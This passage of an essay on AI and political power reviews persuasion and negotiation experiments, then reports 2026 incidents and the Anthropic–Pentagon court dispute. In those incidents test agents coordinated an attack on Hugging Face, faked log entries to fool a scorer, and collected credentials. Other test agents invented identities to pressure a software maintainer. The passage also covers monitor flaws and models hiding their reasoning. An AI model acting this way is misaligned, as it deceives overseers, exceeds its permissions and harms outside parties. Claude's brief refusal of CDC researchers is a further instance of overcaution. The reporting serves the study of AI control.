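Within a country, the same reasoning favours rules against any small group taking complete control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that virtually everyone in the United States might support such rules today, including most of the powerful, who don't know whether they would be in that group. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from a takeover, those people will have more reason to oppose the rules and more power to block them. Campaigning for the rules is also risky. Hadshar warns that drawing attention to the danger could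 lead ambitious people to consider seizing power, or convince them that they must do so before somebody else does.

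## Experiments on AI persuasion, negotiation and group behaviour

Researchers have begun to test parts of these arguments on real people and existing AI systems. They typically assign people at random to talk to an AI system or to another person, or give one side in a negotiation a better agent, and compare the results. Random assignment makes it easier to tell cause from coincidence than in the research on oil states. But the experiments usually last minutes or days, and a loss of political influence could take decades.

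### Persuasion

Campaigners in a democracy gain influence by changing voters' minds. If AI systems did this better than any person, the outcome of political disputes could depend on who had the best AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared the persuasiveness of AI and expert humans.

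In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

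| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have written in their place. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

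The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that a more intelligent agent might not be much more persuasive in a short chat, because people can read only so many claims. But it might choose better claims, and it could talk to the same person every day.

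People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, describes a larger study from 2025 that covered 19 models and around 700 political issues in more than 77,000 surveys of people in Britain. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) reported that in that study and another published on the same day, the more persuasive the AI was, the more it got wrong or made up.

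Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From answers to votes

People who change their answers in a survey may not change their votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real elections by testing AI models that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among more than 5,800 participants, support for the candidates changed more than researchers typically find with video advertisements. About a third of the change remained weeks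 later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

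The models and methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Results about opinions are therefore a poor guide to what people will do, and may be a poor guide to voting too.

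In the fourth experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving.

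Because ballots are secret, researchers usually have to rely on what people say about their votes. They could measure the effect on actual votes more directly by having AI systems contact voters in randomly chosen districts, then comparing the official results there with those in other districts. But if the persuasion worked, the experiment might change who won.

A small effect could decide a close election. Suppose a campaign in a state with six million voters gets 5% of them to have such a conversation, and one in fifty of them changes their vote. The campaign gains 6,000 votes. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. But 6,000 votes would not have changed the result in Florida in 2020, when the margin was more than 370,000. Getting people's attention may also be harder than persuading them, because the participants in these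 experiments earned money for reading to the end.

Both sides in a political contest could use AI, and the effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

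### Negotiation with unequal agents

If every citizen has a personal agent to bargain for them, as Krier suggests, some will have better agents than others. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a worse agent could cost its user. They had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated.

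The baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargaining with each other. Replacing the seller's copy with a weaker model reduced what the seller received by 9.5% on average and 14% in the worst case, while replacing the buyer's copy raised what the buyer paid by 1–2%. These percentages come from only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average price in those cases was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect bargaining over the most expensive items.

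A loss of a few percent in price can be a large loss in profit. With two strong agents, the price ended about 6% below the retail price on average, and with the weakest seller about 17% below it. If a product had a retail price of $100 and cost the seller $80, the seller's profit would fall from about $14 to $3. (The $80 is an assumption for illustration.)

Weak agents also broke their owners' rules. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, agreed to spend more than its budget in almost 12% of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. These models are now old, and Zhu and his colleagues deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions, so newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

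Newer models still get unequal results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the leading models from three companies bargained with one another 1,440 times and reached a deal every time. Sellers represented by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only a 34% share against buyers represented by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 21% against those represented by Google's Gemini-3-Pro. A citizen using one company's best model could therefore still do badly against someone using another's.

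In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees without asking them to approve the deals. In December 2025, each employee told the model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of $100. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees did not know which version was real until the end, when they exchanged the goods from one of the markets where everybody had Opus.

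For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, a person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

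People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that favourable to Opus would occur by chance about one time in six. The participants were a small group of volunteer colleagues, and Anthropic sells both models, so outside researchers should repeat the experiment. But if the finding holds more widely, people with poor agents may never complain or switch, which would make it less likely that competition will keep agents loyal, as Krier hopes.

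Stronger agents do not always take more for themselves. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents learned what the other side cared about but often used this knowledge to accommodate the other side. When only the seller's agent had the information, the buyer gained and the seller lost slightly. Good agents can also increase the combined value of a deal to both sides. In one test in *PieArena* (2026), pairs of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro or Grok-4 agents reached deals with a higher combined value than pairs of humans did. So a person with a mediocre agent might still do better than by bargaining for herself.

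She would also need an agent that respects her wishes while it bargains. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as agents that had to protect their owner's private information and ask for consent when necessary. The best model represented its owner faithfully in 75% of cases and the worst in 6%, while a simple program with fixed rules did so in 92%. When the other side slipped an instruction into a message, the agents obeyed it in 5–57% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that failed in this way could reach a deal and report success, and its owner might never learn that it had revealed her negotiating limit.

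In Mohseni's model, these differences in skill are part of bargaining power, p. The experiments support his claim that one side can take most of the gains even when both sides need the deal. They do not test what happens when the stronger side no longer needs one. A buyer who failed to get the bicycle still had her money, but a population that failed to reach an agreement with a government or an AI population might lose much more.

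### Conventions in groups of agents

Millions of agents could behave differently as a group than any one of them would alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a simple game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), and *Science Advances* published their results in 2025. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points; otherwise each lost 50. An agent could see only its own last five turns, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

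Groups of 24 agents soon agreed on a single letter, although no agent was trying to get the whole group to agree. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Groups developed preferences that their members did not have, so testing a single agent before release would not have revealed them. When copies of Llama 3.1 could choose only between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, consistent with no preference. By their third turn, after a few matches and mismatches, they picked M about 56% of the time, and the group then tended to settle on M.

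The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In a similar experiment with people, it was 25%. The 2% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it represents one agent in a group of 48.

Percentages from such small groups may not apply to millions of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that a group's behaviour did not change in simple proportion to its size. Their follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (2026), combined experiments with a mathematical model of large populations. It found that the share of agents needed to overturn a convention stops changing once the population is large enough, but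 still depends heavily on the language model and the two conventions involved. That share ranged from almost nothing to well over half, and some conventions could not be overturned by a minority of any size. Reversing a change could also be much harder than making it.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions in groups of 20 to 500 AI agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preference for one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on an opinion that their members would not hold alone.

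These findings bear on the hope that many AI systems would restrain one another. In Mohseni's model, misaligned agents spread because they keep more resources than the others. In the letter game, agents do better when they match, so a behaviour can spread without bringing any other advantage. Five separate designs would offer less protection if agents of all five learned from one another. But a committed group could also spread good behaviour, for example if enough agents always insisted on a valid court order before sharing private data.

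However, the agents could easily give up a letter, because they had no reason to prefer one and earned points only for matching. They may not give up obeying a court as easily if developers have trained them firmly to do it, or if disobedience has bad consequences. The groups in the letter game also consisted of copies of one model that met at random, whereas deployed agents would mostly deal with particular partners. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which agents interact with each other also matters.

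Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for people in social simulations. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls this method unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently and with bias. This is a good reason not to predict human politics from the letter game, but a weaker objection to using the game to study agents themselves.

### Helping citizens agree

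Politicians can ignore a divided public more easily than a united one, so AI that helps people agree might increase the public's influence. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how much each member would like them. The members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then revises it.

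*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the British population. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the statements produced after the round of criticism gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

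A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean the AI and the human mediators did equally well. The more important advantage is that an AI mediator can work with many groups at once. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never spoke to one another directly. They therefore had no chance to form the friendships and organisations that people need for a strike or a campaign. Some critics also object to making agreement the goal. A group of tenants and landlords might accept a vague statement about fair rents when the tenants would have gained more from open conflict.

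Whoever runs the mediator has some power over the result. A small change in how the system scores drafts could favour statements that leave the government alone, and participants might not notice, just as the employees with weaker agents did not notice they were getting worse prices. An independent body could run the system and publish every draft.

People's time is also limited. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and return as the discussion continues. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate instead. This would save time but bring back the problem of agents that misrepresent their owners. People would also get less practice in persuading and compromising, skills they would need if the agents failed.

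An older tool, Pol.is, lets people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike, which reveals the points that all sides accept. In 2015 thousands of people in Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government adopted several of the points they agreed on. No law obliged the government to do so, but it faced an election within months, which gave it a reason to listen. Officials did not act on every later consultation.

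None of these experiments used superintelligent agents, and none measured who controls a government. The outcomes closest to political influence were signatures on petitions and statements that a group could accept, and officials can ignore both. A more direct test would give better agents to some towns but not others and record whether councils in the towns with better agents reversed unpopular decisions more often. Even that test would take place in a country whose government still needed its citizens, because no researcher could remove a population's leverage to see how its rulers would respond.

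## What deployed agents have done, and what humans could still stop

In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and a British government institute attacked outside computers or tried to deceive people, although nobody had told them to. None of these agents was superintelligent, and they ran under test conditions that customers never had. But staff had to notice their behavior and stop them, so the incidents give some idea of how much leverage humans now have over AI systems.

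### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it broke in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

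Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, according to Greenblatt's summary of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among them. One stuck agent left a request for help where others could find it, and within hours more than 50 agents had joined.

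The agents took about four hours to develop a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look genuine, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because records of other test runs there might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have passed with the ones they already had.

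The agents were surprisingly well organised. One took over the plans of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Others passed parts of this work on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that began with that agent. The agents used agreed words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid getting in one another's way. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. But the system often broke down, and some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked the work of others.

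More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on another company. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. In a government staffed by such agents, anyone who could post a convincing order might get hundreds of them to act at once.

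A few agents left because they considered the attack unethical, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Copies of one model therefore do not always respond to a situation in the same way, which slightly weakens the fear that the agents in an AI workforce would all obey a plotter. But the agents who refused were far too few to stop this attack.

### When people noticed

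Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Agents first left messages for one another during training on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which unintentionally erased the messages, and testing resumed. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the messages.

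Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own and cut the agents off on 13 July. The attack had lost most of its force by then, because a large group of agents had all stopped running early on 12 July. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

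Other agents gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the test runs, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. By then, 68 days had passed since the first message and eight since the break-in. OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone could use to run it.

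People did stop the agents, but this was easier because the agents did not try to survive. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that they did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, although agents that wanted to avoid a shutdown would have had good reason to do both. The incident therefore does not show whether humans could stop agents that resist, including the ownerless ones Ball expects.

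The agents weren't pursuing political power either, but OpenAI reports that some of them turned from their own tasks to collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and here it occurred in capable agents on real networks. That somewhat weakens Thorstad's complaint that the best-known examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from simple games. But the agents' task was to break into software, and OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating, so they may have been repeating learned behavior. An agent trained to process tax returns would not necessarily do the same.

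The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, all of which looked like small tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer and seldom thought about deceiving people. But people rely on the same records to supervise agents, so the skill would be just as useful for deceiving a human inspector.

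The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues had limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential details. The three investigators spent six days on site and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing services for free. Their remit did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so only OpenAI vouches for its claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company had also improved its monitors with hindsight, and they might do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

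### The AI Security Institute's test runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, had a similar experience two weeks later. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
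|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The maintainer had some leverage because the agent needed their approval, but the agent tried to get it by deception instead of offering anything in return. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

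Nine runs out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves like this, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that agents in other runs found and used. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

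The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed it on the 28th. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, stopping the agents took far less time than noticing the activity. AISI has found no resulting harm and plans an outside review by METR.

### What the companies paused

Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped or delayed work on their own systems. Most of OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

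| Company and start | What stopped | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Both resumed, the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
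| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponed; a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, date not public | An early stage of training for a recent model | Delayed to improve security |
| Anthropic, by November | Some tests that gave models internet access | Temporarily suspended |

OpenAI's September pause in training followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and after which training stopped for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company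 expects to pause again as AI develops.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can still halt its most advanced work. No agent prevented them, and OpenAI accepted considerable costs and delays. But a kill switch failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has since introduced a central system that it says can stop a research model in under a minute, as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the system breaks down, frontier research models stop too.

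A switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it, and OpenAI increasingly relies on AI to judge that. A second model watches each frontier model during training and can order a stop. OpenAI says such a monitor caught the September escape. These monitors are faster than any human inspector, but they belong to the population they watch, which is the arrangement Mohseni warns about. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the two organisations have not checked the fix.

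Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of the amount used by the agents being monitored. With the same chips, a company that monitored nothing could run 120 agents for every 100 that a rival ran with monitoring. This gives a company in a close race a reason to monitor less.

None of the pauses stopped AI development as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI's computing power went to other work during the first pause. Other developers carried on. A company also can't pause open-weight models that people have already downloaded. RAND describes these models, along with millions of agents, as widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. OpenAI expects openly available models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

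By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. These people also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for their monitors, and that some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test what they said about unreleased models. Neither company has announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the most powerful systems until reliable means of control exist, but his proposal isn't binding.

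Another option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this would not make a model safe. The July incident supports that view, because the model mainly responsible was internal. Keeping models internal would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

### What agents still need people for

People's leverage over agents depends partly on whether they can switch the agents off and partly on how much the agents' output would fall if people stopped helping. Mohseni's model represents this second part, called dependence, as 1 − θ. Nobody has measured it directly. The closest figures are self-reported by AI companies and mostly cover their own research.

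Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Code is only part of AI research and development, and in September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its work in that broader category in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact level.

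OpenAI's figures show more dependence on humans. In the six months to September, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. This excludes tasks the agents failed, so they probably needed more help than the figure suggests. But one short correction counts as an intervention, even if the agent did everything else. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

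At Anthropic, the main delay now comes from people checking the code. A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much such a step can matter. If people need a fraction h of the original working time and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If human review took up a fifth of the time a job takes now, and AI did the rest 100 times faster, the whole job would get done only 4.8 times faster. The speedup could not exceed five times, however fast the AI was.

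A bottleneck of this kind gives people leverage only if nobody can skip it. Anthropic reviews code because it chooses to, and a company that trusted its agents or feared a rival could review less. Other delays give people no leverage. Anthropic says that even AI systems able to design their own successors could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows, but a fixed election date makes voters wait longer to respond to a company's agents without slowing the agents down.

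Agents would find it much harder to do without people for physical work, because the computers they run on need constant maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, but people still had to replace broken parts.

AI's independence therefore depends on the period considered. A data centre might run for a day with nobody in the building, so AI's independence over one day is close to 1. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years. The power supply would probably fail long before that without people to maintain it, so AI's independence over a decade is currently close to 0.

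Building new chips requires skills that are scarce even among people. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, delayed its first factory in Arizona by about a year. It blamed a lack of workers with the necessary experience and sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

By this measure humanity as a whole still has nearly all of its leverage over AI, but very few people can use it. A few executives and engineers decided on every pause in 2026. The workers who make the hardware have more leverage than most people, but even they may find it hard to use. When thousands of employees of Samsung Electronics, a leading maker of the memory AI chips need, went on strike in July 2024, the company said production was not disrupted. Most people do work that has no direct connection with AI, and the agents would keep running if those people stopped working.

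Agents have probably done little so far to change ordinary people's leverage over their governments. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software development accounted for nearly half of what agents did through Anthropic's public service, and that other industries had barely begun to use them. These figures cover only one company's customers. But if they are at all typical, governments still depend on human taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police much as they did before, and most of the replacement of people that Kulveit and colleagues fear has yet to happen.

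## What the conflicts of 2026 show about institutions

In 2026 the United States government tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models. The company refused, the government punished it, and two courts disagreed about whether the punishment was legal. The dispute shows what governments, companies, courts and employees can currently make one another do. It gives no evidence about agents with goals of their own, because the AI systems involved were tools.

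### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the terms of use among the undisputed facts. By January 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

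The Department worked under these limits without complaint. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the demand came after Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, reviewed the contracts.

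Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Ball illustrated the second point with weather apps, many of which sell their users' locations. A government agency can buy this data, combine it with records of web use and learn a great deal about a person. National security law often doesn't count this as surveillance. Agencies have done this kind of analysis only for important targets because it takes analysts so long, and AI would remove that limit. "All lawful uses" could therefore include much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

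### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts and that is normally used against companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rested on conflicting claims, that Claude was too dangerous to buy and that it was too important to do without.

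Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

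Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

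| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated the constitution | Harmless error |
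| Result | Permanent injunction against this designation and the wider bans | Department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The two courts mostly interpreted different laws, so both interpretations could be right. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a hostile motive. The court held that the second law doesn't require one, while the dissenting judge thought it did. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the reasons for the punishment, using largely the same record. The California court relied on the government's own words, including a memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is strong evidence that criticism played a part, though it doesn't prove that a silent refusal would have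 gone unpunished.

The appeals court also relied on the way Anthropic trains Claude. The government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a model already running on military systems, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the training could still constrain operations. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed the problem.

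The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

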